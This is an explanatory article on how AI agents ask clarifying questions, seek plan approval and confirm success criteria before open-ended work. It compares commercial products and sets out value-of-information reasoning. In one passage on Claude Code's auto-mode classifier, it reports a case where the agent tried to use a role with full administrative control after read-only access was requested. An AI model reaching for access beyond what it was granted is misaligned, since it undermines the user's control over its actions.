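# Clarifying questions and approval of plans and success criteria before AI agents start open-ended tasks

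## What it means to check a goal before starting

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, reading files, and running code. It chooses each step based on the last. Users' requests often leave a lot unsaid, so many agents check the request with the user before starting the long part of the work. They ask questions, show a plan and wait for approval, or propose standards for the user to judge the result by. It is not obvious that these checks help, because they take up the user's time, the user may accept a plan without reading it, and an agent that is good at guessing what the user wants doesn't need to check.

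### One request, four ways to begin

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "give me a report about deep research agents". A deep research agent searches and reads for minutes or longer, then returns a long cited report. Read literally, the request covers a huge field, including how these systems handle memory, which base models they run on, and what they do for finance or health care. But the user is an AI product manager who cares only about closed-source products, whose makers keep the code and model private. This unstated preference is the user's latent intent.

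If the agent guesses, Luo and colleagues expect the report to follow the model's own leanings. They imagine one that centres on ReAct, a 2022 method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. That report might please an engineer, but the product manager would have a long and possibly accurate report on the wrong subject.

Luo and colleagues' example ends here, but suppose the agent had first asked whether the product manager wanted a technical account of how the systems work or a comparison of products on the market. The product manager picks the comparison and adds that open-source projects don't matter. That exchange takes perhaps a minute, but it works only because the agent asked a good question. If the agent had asked how long the report should be, the product manager would have answered and still received the pages on ReAct.

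An agent that shows a plan might list five parts: the origins of the field, ReAct and its successors, designs for memory, open-source frameworks, and commercial products. The product manager can then catch the misunderstanding before any research happens, but only by reading the list and noticing that four of the five parts are useless. Doing that and striking them out takes longer than clicking "approve".

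An agent that proposes success criteria might suggest that a good report covers at least ten systems, explains the architecture of each, and cites a source for every claim. The product manager could limit the systems to closed-source products, ask for price and features instead of architecture, and keep the citation requirement. These criteria don't specify how the agent should do the research.

### Three kinds of check, and permission prompts

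A clarifying question is one the agent asks the user to learn what the user wants. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* describes this step in ChatGPT, where a separate model helps establish the user's preferences, goals or constraints before the research begins. Developers who call the research models directly get this step only if they build it. Without it, the model starts work on whatever text it receives, as in the guessing case above.

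In plan approval, the agent shows the user what it intends to do and waits for them to accept, edit or reject the plan. Google's developers' guide *Gemini Deep Research agent* gives an example. A user asks for "some research on Google TPUs", Google's own AI chips, and the agent returns a plan. The user wants less history and more on how the chips differ from competitors' hardware, so the agent revises the plan and starts the research once the user approves. This is very close to the product manager's situation, except that this user reads the plan.

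In criteria confirmation, the agent proposes how the user will judge success (tests, a checklist, a rubric) and the user accepts or changes the proposal. In the coding agent from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, the user states an objective and the agent drafts acceptance criteria for review before it starts. Criteria for open-ended work can be quite exact without dictating the answer. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital work, averages 7.6 criteria per request. In one task, the agent searches public listings for a studio to rent and recommends one to three properties. One criterion is that every monthly cost and move-in cost stays under its cap, and another is that the property's own listing page supports the rent quoted. Many different recommendations would pass. *EverydayBench* supplies these criteria itself, whereas criteria confirmation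 would show a similar list to the person looking for the studio.

Unlike a goal check, a permission prompt asks the user to allow one particular action during the work, such as running a command. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Such prompts guard against harmful actions but do very little for the product manager, who could reasonably approve each web page the agent asks to open and still get a report on ReAct.

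These steps are easy to confuse because they are closely linked in practice. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, permission requests and clarifying questions go through the same function, and the agent pauses on either until it gets a reply. They are still separate mechanisms, since clarifying questions reach the user even in a mode that Anthropic designed to bypass permission prompts. Plan approval can overlap with permissions too. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and proposes but normally cannot edit files until the user agrees. The option the user chooses to approve the plan also determines whether they will review each later edit.

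The distinction matters for reading the evidence because each step requires something different of the user. To answer a clarifying question, the product manager only has to state what they already know. To approve a plan properly, they have to find any faults in a text that looks reasonable, and they may rubber-stamp it, meaning approve it without checking well enough to notice a fault. To respond to a permission prompt, they have to judge the risk of a single action. Evidence that programmers click through prompts for shell commands therefore doesn't show that they ignore plans, and a test in which answering questions raises an agent's success rate doesn't show that approving plans would do the same.

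### Why long tasks raise the stakes

In an ordinary chat, the product manager would have seen ReAct in the first reply and corrected the misunderstanding with one message. Luo and colleagues contrast this with deep research, where the agent may browse and read for 30 minutes before the user sees anything. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from office work, in which an agent preparing a quarterly report takes 30 actions to build a table before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step would have saved all of that work. A wrong assumption at the start can also spread through the whole result, because later steps build on earlier ones, and some actions are hard to reverse.

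Questions are also more disruptive when tasks are long. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks: a question breaks the user's concentration on other work, the agent sits idle until the answer comes, and too many questions erode trust. A user who handed over a task to stop thinking about it may resent being called back. According to the paper, an agent should ask when the value of information (how much the expected result improves if the agent learns something before it acts) outweighs these drawbacks. A check at the very start should be less disruptive, because the user has only just typed the request and is probably still at the screen.

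Finding out what someone wants before building it is an old practice that software engineers call requirements elicitation. A client's signature on a written specification or a set of acceptance tests is a clear precursor of plan approval and criteria confirmation. Research on search and question answering studied a narrower problem, short queries with several possible meanings. The earlier work that Gulati and colleagues cite includes Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III's 2018 method for ranking clarifying questions by the expected value of a perfect answer. It also includes two test collections from 2020, AmbigQA, on ambiguous questions, and ClariQ, on generating clarifying questions in dialogue. Pu and colleagues point out that asking a question had almost no downside in those settings. The newer problem is deciding when to ask if both the question and a mistake have serious downsides.

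### What a request can leave out

An underspecified task is a request that leaves out something the agent needs to produce what the user wants. Pu and colleagues sort these gaps into four kinds, based on what information was missing when agents failed on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. Gulati and colleagues use the same four kinds. The last column of the table below applies them to the product manager.

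| Missing | What the agent does not know | Example from Pu and colleagues | The product manager's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to deliver, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? | A product comparison or a technical survey? |
| Constraint | Rules, limits or methods | "List top customers." Top by revenue? | Closed-source products only |
| Input | Which data, file or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one, and where is it? | Company documentation or academic papers? |
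| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team." Which team? | The reader manages products and does not build agents |

These categories can overlap. "Closed-source only" is a constraint because it is a rule about what to include, but an agent that knew the reader's job might have inferred it. One good question about context could therefore reveal the constraint too.

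A more serious difficulty in applying this scheme to the running example is that Pu and colleagues study requests that lack something the agent needs to succeed. They deliberately exclude requests like the product manager's, which have several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer. If an agent guesses the wrong name for an output file, the task fails and a program can detect the failure, whereas a report with the wrong emphasis is only less useful, and someone has to judge how much less. Results from one setting are therefore a weak guide to the size of the effect in the other.

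### Simulated users

Testing whether clarifying questions help requires someone to answer them, and hiring people for thousands of runs is slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use a simulated user, a second language model that has the missing information and replies when the agent asks.

One of Pu and colleagues' tasks shows how this works. The full instruction tells the agent to take an attendance file and a list of salary rates, calculate each employee's total earnings, and create a payroll spreadsheet. The researchers remove the words about calculating earnings and give the agent what remains. The simulated user sees the full instruction, the shortened one and a list of what is missing. If the agent asks what it should calculate, the simulated user supplies the missing words. If it asks about something the original instruction never covered, the simulated user has orders not to invent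 an answer. (In this case the shortened version still asks for a column headed "Total Earnings", which is a fair hint. Agents can sometimes recover a missing detail without help, and the researchers ran trials to find out which gaps really mattered.)

This gives the experimenter tight control, since the simulated user always has the right answer, but simulated users don't behave quite like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in 165 airline and retail service tasks. The models were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty, and tended to change course quietly after an agent's mistake, where a person would object. On the paper's 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while people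 compared with other people scored 92.7. The models' cooperativeness also raised the agents' success rates above those they achieved with people.

The error in simulated results can go in either direction, so subtracting a fixed amount from each result would not correct it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a similar comparison on retail tasks. They found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the users moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points, enough to hide a modest gain from asking questions.

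Both studies concern customer service, and their participants worked from a written scenario. A person with a half-formed idea for a report probably differs from a simulated user even more than those participants did. The simulated product manager starts with the requirement that only closed-source products matter, whereas a real one may discover this when they see a draft plan.

### Pass@3

Many of these tests report a figure called pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers run the agent three times from the same starting point, count the task as passed if any run meets all the requirements, and average over tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

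pass@3 = 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

An agent that succeeds half the time therefore scores 87.5%. That is a reasonable measure of what the agent can do, but a user who waits half an hour for a report usually gets only one attempt.

Pass@3 also gives generous credit for lucky guesses, which matters when a request leaves out information. Suppose a request omits the file format, and the agent picks at random among three equally likely formats but does everything else perfectly. A single attempt succeeds 33% of the time, while pass@3 is about 70%. A clarifying question that settles the format raises both figures to 100%, a gain of 67 points for a user who runs the task once but only 30 points in pass@3. If the agent instead makes the same wrong guess every time, both figures are zero without the question, and the two gains are equal. A reported gain in pass@3 can therefore understate how much a question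 helps someone who runs the task once, and by how much depends on whether the agent's guesses vary.

Pass@3 requires each attempt to be judged a clear success or failure. Payroll spreadsheets and code repairs can be judged this way, but research reports can't. Luo and colleagues trained a model to ask questions before the research starts and found that the reports improved. They had to measure the improvement with graded scores for qualities such as depth and how well the report followed instructions.

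## How current products ask questions and seek approval

In late 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen handle the same request differently before starting work. ChatGPT may ask questions and then shows a plan, Gemini shows a plan, and Qwen asks a question and then starts. Coding agents mostly let the user choose between switching on a planning mode and having the agent start at once. These differences affect how much the user has to do before work starts and how easily a plan can be approved without anyone reading it.

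### ChatGPT and OpenAI's research models

In ChatGPT, the user turns on deep research, describes the outcome they want, and can choose which websites, files or connected apps the agent searches. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the agent may then ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a research plan that the user can change before the research begins. So the agent decides whether to ask questions, but proposing a plan is a standard step. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes the plan as a summary of what ChatGPT will research, which the user can edit or cancel.

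After the plan stage, users can still correct the agent while the research runs. They can follow its progress, interrupt it to change the focus, and change which sources it may use. The product manager who missed the useless parts of the plan could still stop the agent when it starts reading about ReAct, if they are watching. OpenAI's help page doesn't state whether the research waits for a user who neither edits nor accepts the plan, or guarantee that the report will follow each part of the plan.

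Developers who call OpenAI's research models from their own programs, through its API, have to add the clarifying step themselves, and OpenAI provides sample code for it in its developer guide. (The sample now uses GPT-5.6, although the text around it still gives GPT-4.1 as its example.)

The sample instructions forbid the clarifying model to do any research, so it has to base its questions on the request and what it already knows. It could easily ask the product manager whether the report should cover products or methods, but it would be much less likely to ask about a distinction that only shows up in the search results, such as a new product that half the sources classify differently.

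After the user answers the questions, ChatGPT rewrites the request and the answers into a longer prompt for the research model. OpenAI's sample instructions for this step require the rewriting model to include every preference the user gave and to mark any missing essential detail as open-ended instead of inventing an answer. If nobody had asked the product manager about closed-source products, the research model would be told to accept any kind of system. That instruction would accurately reflect the request but would still produce pages on open-source frameworks. OpenAI's guide describes no step that shows the user the expanded prompt, so a mistake in it could reach the research model without the user seeing it.

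OpenAI has also shown developers a design in which a separate agent decides whether to ask clarifying questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI is teaching developers how to build deep research agents* describes a version in which a triage agent examines the query first and a clarification agent asks questions only if necessary. An instruction agent then writes the research request, and a research agent carries it out.

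The API offers little opportunity for approval once the research starts. OpenAI's API normally requires approval before each call to a connected data source. An earlier copy of OpenAI's guide required developers to switch this off for deep research, on the grounds that searching and fetching only read data. That is a reasonable view of the safety risk, but it leaves the person who made the request with no say after the opening questions unless the developer adds another approval step.

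### Gemini's editable plan

In the Gemini app, the user selects Deep Research and submits a request, and Gemini responds with a plan and the buttons "Edit plan" and "Start research". According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the research begins when the user clicks "Start research", so a user who leaves without clicking it gets no report. After clicking, the user can leave while the research runs, which usually takes 5 to 10 minutes, and Gemini sends a notification when the report is ready.

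According to Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time*, "Edit plan" takes users back to the chat, where each suggestion they make produces a revised plan. The product manager could write "only closed-source products" instead of striking out four parts one by one, then check the new version.

*How Deep Research Works* (Sridhar and Selvan, 2025), a talk by an engineer and a product manager at Google, explains why Gemini shows a plan before it starts research. Selvan wanted users to see that Gemini was about to do something slower than an ordinary chat reply. The plan also let them steer the research, much as a good analyst explains an approach before starting work. Users have to read the plan to steer the research, but even those who don't read it can tell that they should expect a wait.

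The talk also suggests that the plan a user approves sets a general direction, which the agent follows only loosely. Sridhar described a model that looks at what it has found so far before choosing its next step. In a search about shot-put scholarships, for example, the agent has found the requirements for one division of American college sport and sees that it still has to look up the other two. Nobody can list all such steps before the reading starts, and an agent that stuck to its first plan would probably do worse research.

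Plan approval is off by default for developers who call the Gemini agent from a program. Unless they turn on a setting named "collaborative_planning", the research starts immediately. With the setting on, the agent returns a plan and stops, and each further message produces another plan. Schmid, in *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API*, warns that a message such as "go ahead" does not start the research while the setting is on. Google treats a follow-up request that omits the setting as approval, so a program can approve a plan that no person has read.

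Amazon's Quick Research has a slightly different review screen. AWS's *Review and finalize research plan* describes a pane of AI-generated suggestions for improving the plan and a field where the user can type changes, such as topics to exclude or facts about their specialism. The suggestions might help users notice faults they would have missed, but they also add text to skim.

### Qwen's opening question

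By default, Qwen's research model asks a clarifying question before it starts searching. In the example from Alibaba Cloud's *Deep research (Qwen-Deep-Research)*, the user requests research on artificial intelligence in education, and the model asks which applications to focus on. The model starts searching after the user names personalized learning and intelligent assessment. Alibaba Cloud says the question "is not redundant", because it settles the scope before several rounds of slow searching. A developer can turn the question off with one setting, as Alibaba Cloud does in its example of research in a private knowledge base.

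Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Deep-Research API reference* describes two separate requests to the model, one for its clarifying question and one for the research. The second request includes the user's original prompt, the model's question and the user's answer. If the user never answers, the research doesn't start unless the developer has programmed it to proceed without an answer.

Qwen also writes a research outline, but only after the user has answered its clarifying question. The model streams the outline to the developer's program and then searches for up to 15 rounds, with no documented pause for the user to correct or approve the outline. Luo and colleagues tested both Qwen's built-in question and OpenAI's separate clarifying model as alternatives to the model they trained.

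### Plans in coding agents

Users turn on plan mode in Claude Code with a keyboard shortcut or by starting a request with "/plan". According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude can run commands without asking while it plans if an automated check is available and approves them.

When the plan is ready, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed. An older copy of *Choose a permission mode* lists three ways to approve: let Claude continue in auto mode, accept its file edits automatically, or review each edit by hand. The user can also keep planning and send Claude feedback for another round. With each approval option, the user can first clear the planning conversation from Claude's context. Claude would then presumably have the written plan but not the discussion behind it, so a preference the user mentioned during planning could be lost if Claude left it out of the plan.

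None of these ways of approving a plan ensures by itself that Claude follows it. In auto mode, for instance, a harmless edit to a file that the plan never mentioned could pass the safety check. Users can catch such departures by reviewing each edit, but that brings back many of the interruptions that approving a plan might have avoided. The plan may also be hard to judge. Leth (2026), in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, complains that considered choices and arbitrary ones read equally well.

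Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI, can enter plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous, so a vague request may lead to a review the user didn't ask for. According to xAI's *Plan mode*, the program blocks the agent from editing anything except its plan file until the user approves. The user can comment on particular lines, request changes or quit. Grok Build's auto and always-approve settings do not skip this review, and plan mode stays on until the user approves or quits. However, the user can approve the plan with one press of the "a" key, and an empty plan opens the same review screen as a full one.

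### Questions in coding agents

Claude asks clarifying questions through the AskUserQuestion tool. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* explains that Claude writes the questions and a set of options for each, and the program shows them to the user. One sample question asks how to format the output and offers "Summary" or "Detailed". Another asks which sections to include and allows several answers. Users can answer multiple-choice questions quickly, but the options include only what the model has already thought of. These questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude explores the code before it asks. This gives it an advantage over OpenAI's clarifying model, because it can ask about something it has just found in the user's files.

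Programs built with Anthropic's toolkit wait indefinitely for an answer, so a developer who expects long absences can save the session, let the program exit and resume later. Claude Code used to continue past an unanswered question by default, but now does so only if the user turns on a timeout. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* reports that when the time runs out, Claude Code takes whichever option is selected in the dialog. With a short timeout, a user who steps away can therefore submit an answer without having considered the options. The article recommends a longer timeout, such as ten minutes, or none at all when important decisions may come up.

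Claude Code doesn't auto-approve these questions in any mode, but a question still might not reach a person. An agent can't ask one if a developer limits it to a list of tools that leaves out AskUserQuestion. In a mode for unattended scripts, Claude Code denies almost anything that would normally prompt the user, so the agent presumably has to work without an answer.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a similar restriction. Its agent can ask the user one to three structured questions and wait for answers, but OpenClaw's *Ask user* limits the tool to the main session. Subagents, which the main agent starts for parts of a job, cannot use it. A subagent given a vague task has to guess or hand the problem back.

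The table compares the main steps. "Not stated" refers to the maker's help page.

| Product | What the user gets | Can it be skipped? | If nobody replies | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | Sometimes questions, then an editable plan | The agent decides whether to ask | Not stated | The user can interrupt and redirect |
| OpenAI research models through the API | Nothing, unless the developer adds it | Yes, absent by default | Depends on the developer | The model starts on the prompt it receives |
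| Gemini app | Editable plan | No, the user must click "Start research" | No research | The agent adapts its steps to what it finds |
| Gemini through the API | Editable plan, if switched on | Yes, off by default | No research | As in the app |
| Qwen through the API | Clarifying question | Yes, with one setting | No research, unless the program continues | The agent outlines and searches without another stop |
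| Claude Code plan mode | Plan to approve or send back | Yes, the user chooses the mode | No edits to the code | The user's choice limits kinds of action |
| Claude Code AskUserQuestion | Multiple-choice questions | No mode auto-approves them | Claude waits, unless the user set a timeout | Claude continues with the answer |
| Grok Build plan mode | Plan, with comments on single lines | The user can quit, but auto mode does not skip it | Plan mode stays on | The agent can edit other files |

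### Fewer stops during the work

While these checks on the goal remain, permission prompts have become much rarer. Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative as a research preview, explaining that the old default made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking those it judges risky.

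Auto mode then became the default in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on most paid plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had set another default. Enterprise customers and developers using the API still had to opt in at that point. Version 2.1.283 made auto mode the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally. That version was out by 28 September, when Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) discussed the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users. The company justified the August change partly with usage records and a study of paid testers, in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

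Auto mode can still interrupt the user. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

Plan mode is still one of Claude Code's six permission modes, despite Aleinikov's subtitle, "Why Plan Mode Died", and a user can approve a plan and have Claude carry it out in auto mode. But users who don't choose a mode now see far fewer prompts. They used to see one before most edits and commands, and might have noticed from one of them that Claude had misunderstood the task. Catching a misunderstanding now depends more on whether Claude asks a question.

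The classifier can catch some misunderstandings. Anthropic reports an internal case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier could detect the mismatch only because the employee had written "read-only". It wouldn't catch the misunderstanding in the product manager's case, because the product manager never wrote "closed-source" and every search about ReAct would be safe.

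### What companies tell agents about when to ask

Developers give their agents quite different instructions about asking questions. Anthropic has Claude use AskUserQuestion when it needs direction on a task with "multiple valid approaches". In its sample instructions, OpenAI tells the clarifying model to gather "all the information needed" for the research, but to be concise and not ask for anything unnecessary or already given. OpenClaw is stricter, reserving questions for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user" and excluding routine confirmation and anything the agent can work out from the request, the code or "a sensible default".

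These rules conflict when a user has a preference but the agent also has a reasonable default. In the product manager's case, Anthropic's wording favours asking, because a technical survey and a product comparison are both valid approaches. OpenAI's clarifying model would probably ask too, since the research needs a scope. An agent following OpenClaw's rule could decide that a general overview is a sensible default and proceed, or decide that the user should choose the report's purpose and ask. The wording allows either, so two models could apply it differently.

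Another way to handle a missing preference is to leave it open, as in OpenAI's rewriting instructions. This suits research better than coding. A report can cover both closed-source and open-source systems, though the reader won't want some of the pages. But a new software project usually needs a particular database, so someone has to choose one even if the user has stated no preference. Anthropic's guide gives this choice as an example of something Claude may need to ask about.

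The companies also differ on whether a detailed request needs a question. OpenAI tells developers they can skip both clarification and rewriting if the prompt is detailed enough. Qwen's documented flow starts with a question unless the developer turns it off, so asking doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but the question may delay a user who has already explained everything.

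## When a question is worth its cost

OpenClaw asks only about decisions that belong to the user, while Qwen's research model asks a question by default before it starts. Neither rule involves weighing the chance of a misunderstanding against the nuisance of an interruption. Decision theory offers a standard way to do this if the agent can roughly quantify its uncertainty.

### The value of one question

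Suppose an agent is considering several readings of a request. Write *b*(θ) for the probability it gives to reading θ, and *U*(θ, *a*) for how much the user would value result *a* if θ is what they meant. An agent that starts at once should aim for the result with the highest expected value:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) · *U*(θ, *a*), summing over the readings θ.

If the agent first asks question *q* and hears answer *y*, it revises its probabilities and picks the best result under the new ones. It can't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers. The value of information is the improvement over starting at once:

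VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) · *V*(*b* given *y*) − *V*(*b*), summing over the answers *y*.

The agent should ask a question *q* when VoI(*q*) is greater than *c*, the question's cost to the user. Before that cost is subtracted, VoI(*q*) can't be negative, because an agent that reasons correctly can ignore an unhelpful answer. It is zero if every possible answer would lead to the same result. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states slightly more broadly that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the worth of its next actions.

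Suppose the product manager wants a report on deep research agents, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the manager wanting a technical survey and 0.4 to a product comparison. In this made-up example, the right report is worth 100, the wrong one is worth 20, and asking a question subtracts 5. If the agent doesn't ask, its best guess is the technical survey, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 on average. Asking always leads to the right report, so it is worth 100 − 5 = 95.

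If the agent is 95% sure that the user wants the technical survey, guessing has an expected value of 96 and asking is no longer worthwhile. With these values, the agent should ask only if the chance that the likelier reading is wrong is above 6.25%.

However, being less sure doesn't always make a question worthwhile. If the probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4, but the product manager could easily adapt the wrong report, so that it is worth 90, guessing yields 96, as before. The agent still shouldn't ask, although it is nearly as uncertain as it could be between two readings. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would get one of these cases wrong.

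The answer may also be unreliable. If the product manager picks the right option only 80% of the time, asking yields 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, or 79 after subtracting 5 for the question. That is still more than the 68 expected from the agent's first guess. An answer that is right 60% of the time or less has no value, because the agent does at least as well by keeping its first guess.

All of this assumes that the agent asks before it starts work. A question is usually worth less once the agent has spent time on a wrong guess, and Gulati and colleagues have measured this decline.

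### Approval with the same numbers

A similar calculation shows what plan approval depends on. It is only an illustration, with no experiment behind its numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the plan is wrong, *d* the share of wrong plans the user catches, *L* the loss avoided when they catch one, *c* the cost of the review, and *H* the expected harm from bad edits to good plans. Then

net value of review = *p* · *d* · *L* − *H* − *c*.

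In the product manager's case, *p* is 0.4 and *L* is 80, the difference between the right and wrong reports. Let *c* be 5 and *H* be zero. A user who catches every wrong plan gains 32 before *c* is subtracted, the same as from a perfectly answered question. After *c* is subtracted, a user who catches one in ten has a net loss of 1.8, and a user who catches half has a net gain of 11. The break-even catch rate is about 16%.

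Review can also spoil good plans. The expected loss from this, *H*, is easy to forget because people tend to think of review as only removing mistakes. For example, a product manager in a hurry might strike out a section on architecture that would have explained why one product is slower than another. Suppose users spoil one good plan in ten this way and lose 20 each time. Six plans in ten are good, so *H* is 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.2, and the break-even catch rate rises to about 19%.

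In practice *c* and *d* rise together, because careful reading takes longer and finds more. Approving a plan without reading it can do harm that the formula leaves out. The approval may lead someone to trust the report more than they should, or it may replace a question that the user would have answered properly. The formula makes such an approval look nearly harmless because the user spends almost no time and catches nothing. The formula also can't supply *d*, which has to be estimated by watching people review plans.

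### Where the reasoning comes from

Ronald Howard gave the value of information its usual form in 1966, building on earlier statistical work by Raiffa and Schlaifer. Howard objected that information theory measured uncertainty without regard to its consequences. In the case of the easily adapted report, an agent may be very uncertain about what the user wants and still gain little by asking, because a wrong guess is easy to fix.

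Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied expected utility to software that had to decide whether to help. LookOut, a Microsoft Research program, read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Opening an unwanted calendar is worse than asking an unwanted question, but if the user does want the calendar, asking first only delays it. Comparing the expected utilities therefore gives two probability thresholds. The software should do nothing below the lower one, act above the upper one, and ask in between.

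The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, so LookOut then needs a higher probability before acting. Users could set either the utilities or the two thresholds directly. A deep research agent can rarely do nothing, but two thresholds can still determine when it should ask. With the first set of numbers for the product manager, the agent should write the comparison if the probability of the technical reading is below 6.25%, write the survey if it is above 93.75%, and ask in between.

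LookOut had only one thing to ask about, whereas Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, studied how to choose among many questions. In their example, someone on a forum for Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, wants help configuring environment variables. It is useful to ask which version of Ubuntu they have. Asking who made their wifi card is unlikely to produce a helpful answer. Asking whether they run one exact version of the system's kernel is also a poor choice, because the helper would learn almost nothing from "no" or "I don't know".

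Their model estimates how likely each possible answer to a candidate question is and how much it would improve the post, then scores the question by the average improvement, weighted by likelihood. They trained it on about 62,000 forum posts with the questions people had asked and the replies, then had ten experts judge ten candidate questions for each of 500 other posts. In 27.7% of cases, the model's top choice was a question that at least one of two experts had called the best, compared with 25.2% for a comparable neural network and 17.5% for random choice. The gain is small, though the experts rarely agreed on a single best question. The ranking also doesn't determine whether to ask at all, because Rao and Daumé's score doesn't subtract the value of acting immediately or the burden of an interruption.

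### How language-model agents estimate the numbers

Because a research agent isn't given figures such as 0.6, 100 or 5, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model supply most of them. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, proposes some multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, predicts how the user would answer in each case, and re-estimates the probabilities after each predicted answer. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question is worth its cost.

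The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, a combination that should be hard to handle with a single confidence threshold. Laboratory tasks come with the points and the cost per question already fixed, but in a real product someone has to choose these values, and the method can't show whether they chose well.

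A more common approach picks the question with the largest expected information gain, and does not use values. This is the question that should reduce uncertainty the most. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) treats each question as an experiment, as in Bayesian experimental design. The agent first writes a sample of possible solutions and a few candidate questions. It works out what answer each solution implies for each question, then asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly. A yes-or-no question that splits them in half yields one bit of information, the maximum for two answers.

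In an animal-guessing game, this method beat simply prompting a model for a good question. It also worked on programming tasks, where each "question" was a proposed test case and running the correct program gave the answer. In both settings, the advantage was smaller with GPT-4o-mini, the more capable of the two OpenAI models tested. GPT-4o-mini is now long out of date, so current models may gain less from the method.

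Kobalczyk and colleagues' agent did better when it treated its sampled solutions as equally likely than when it weighted them by the model's own probabilities. Those probabilities can favor solutions that an individual user doesn't want. In the product manager example, an agent biased towards ReAct might assign a 95% probability to its reader wanting ReAct. If only 60% of such readers do, the agent will calculate that a question isn't worth asking and will average 68 instead of the 95 it would get by asking.

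Information gain ignores how much a wrong guess would matter, which is the fault Howard complained of. Suppose the agent thinks the product manager is equally likely to want a long report or a short one, and the wrong length lowers the report's value by only 2. Asking about length yields 1 bit, slightly more than the 0.97 bits from asking whether the report should cover methods or products. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore ask about length first, even though that question is worth 1 and the question about coverage is worth 32.

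Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their agent generates several versions of what the user might want, simulates answers to possible questions, and scores the action it would take after each answer. When planning household tasks for simulated users, it reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than choosing questions by information gain. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and they asked fewer questions with more reasoning effort.

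Information gain is still useful as a training signal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They rewarded each question by how much its answer raised the model's estimate of the probability of the customer's true goal. Asking nothing earned zero reward. During training, the simulated customer revealed details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise vague questions would have been rewarded too. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%.

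That last figure is hard to reconcile with the theory, which says that extra questions should take time but never make the result worse if the agent can always ignore an answer. Deng and colleagues also found that success rose and then levelled off or fell as they allowed more questions, and they suspect that the extra conversation distracts the agent. With real language models, then, asking a question risks making the result worse as well as taking the user's time.

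### Doubt about the request and doubt about the work

An agent can be unsure because the user said too little or because the job is hard, and asking the user helps mainly in the first case. If a shopper asks for "a shirt", the agent should ask about size or colour, but if the shopper has specified everything and 200 shirts look similar, it should search more carefully. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between these two causes of uncertainty.

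In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent reports two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in its next action and one for how incomplete the request is. The second number ranges from 0, for a request with exactly one correct interpretation, to 1, for a request missing critical details. The agent must ask for clarification if this number is 0.5 or higher.

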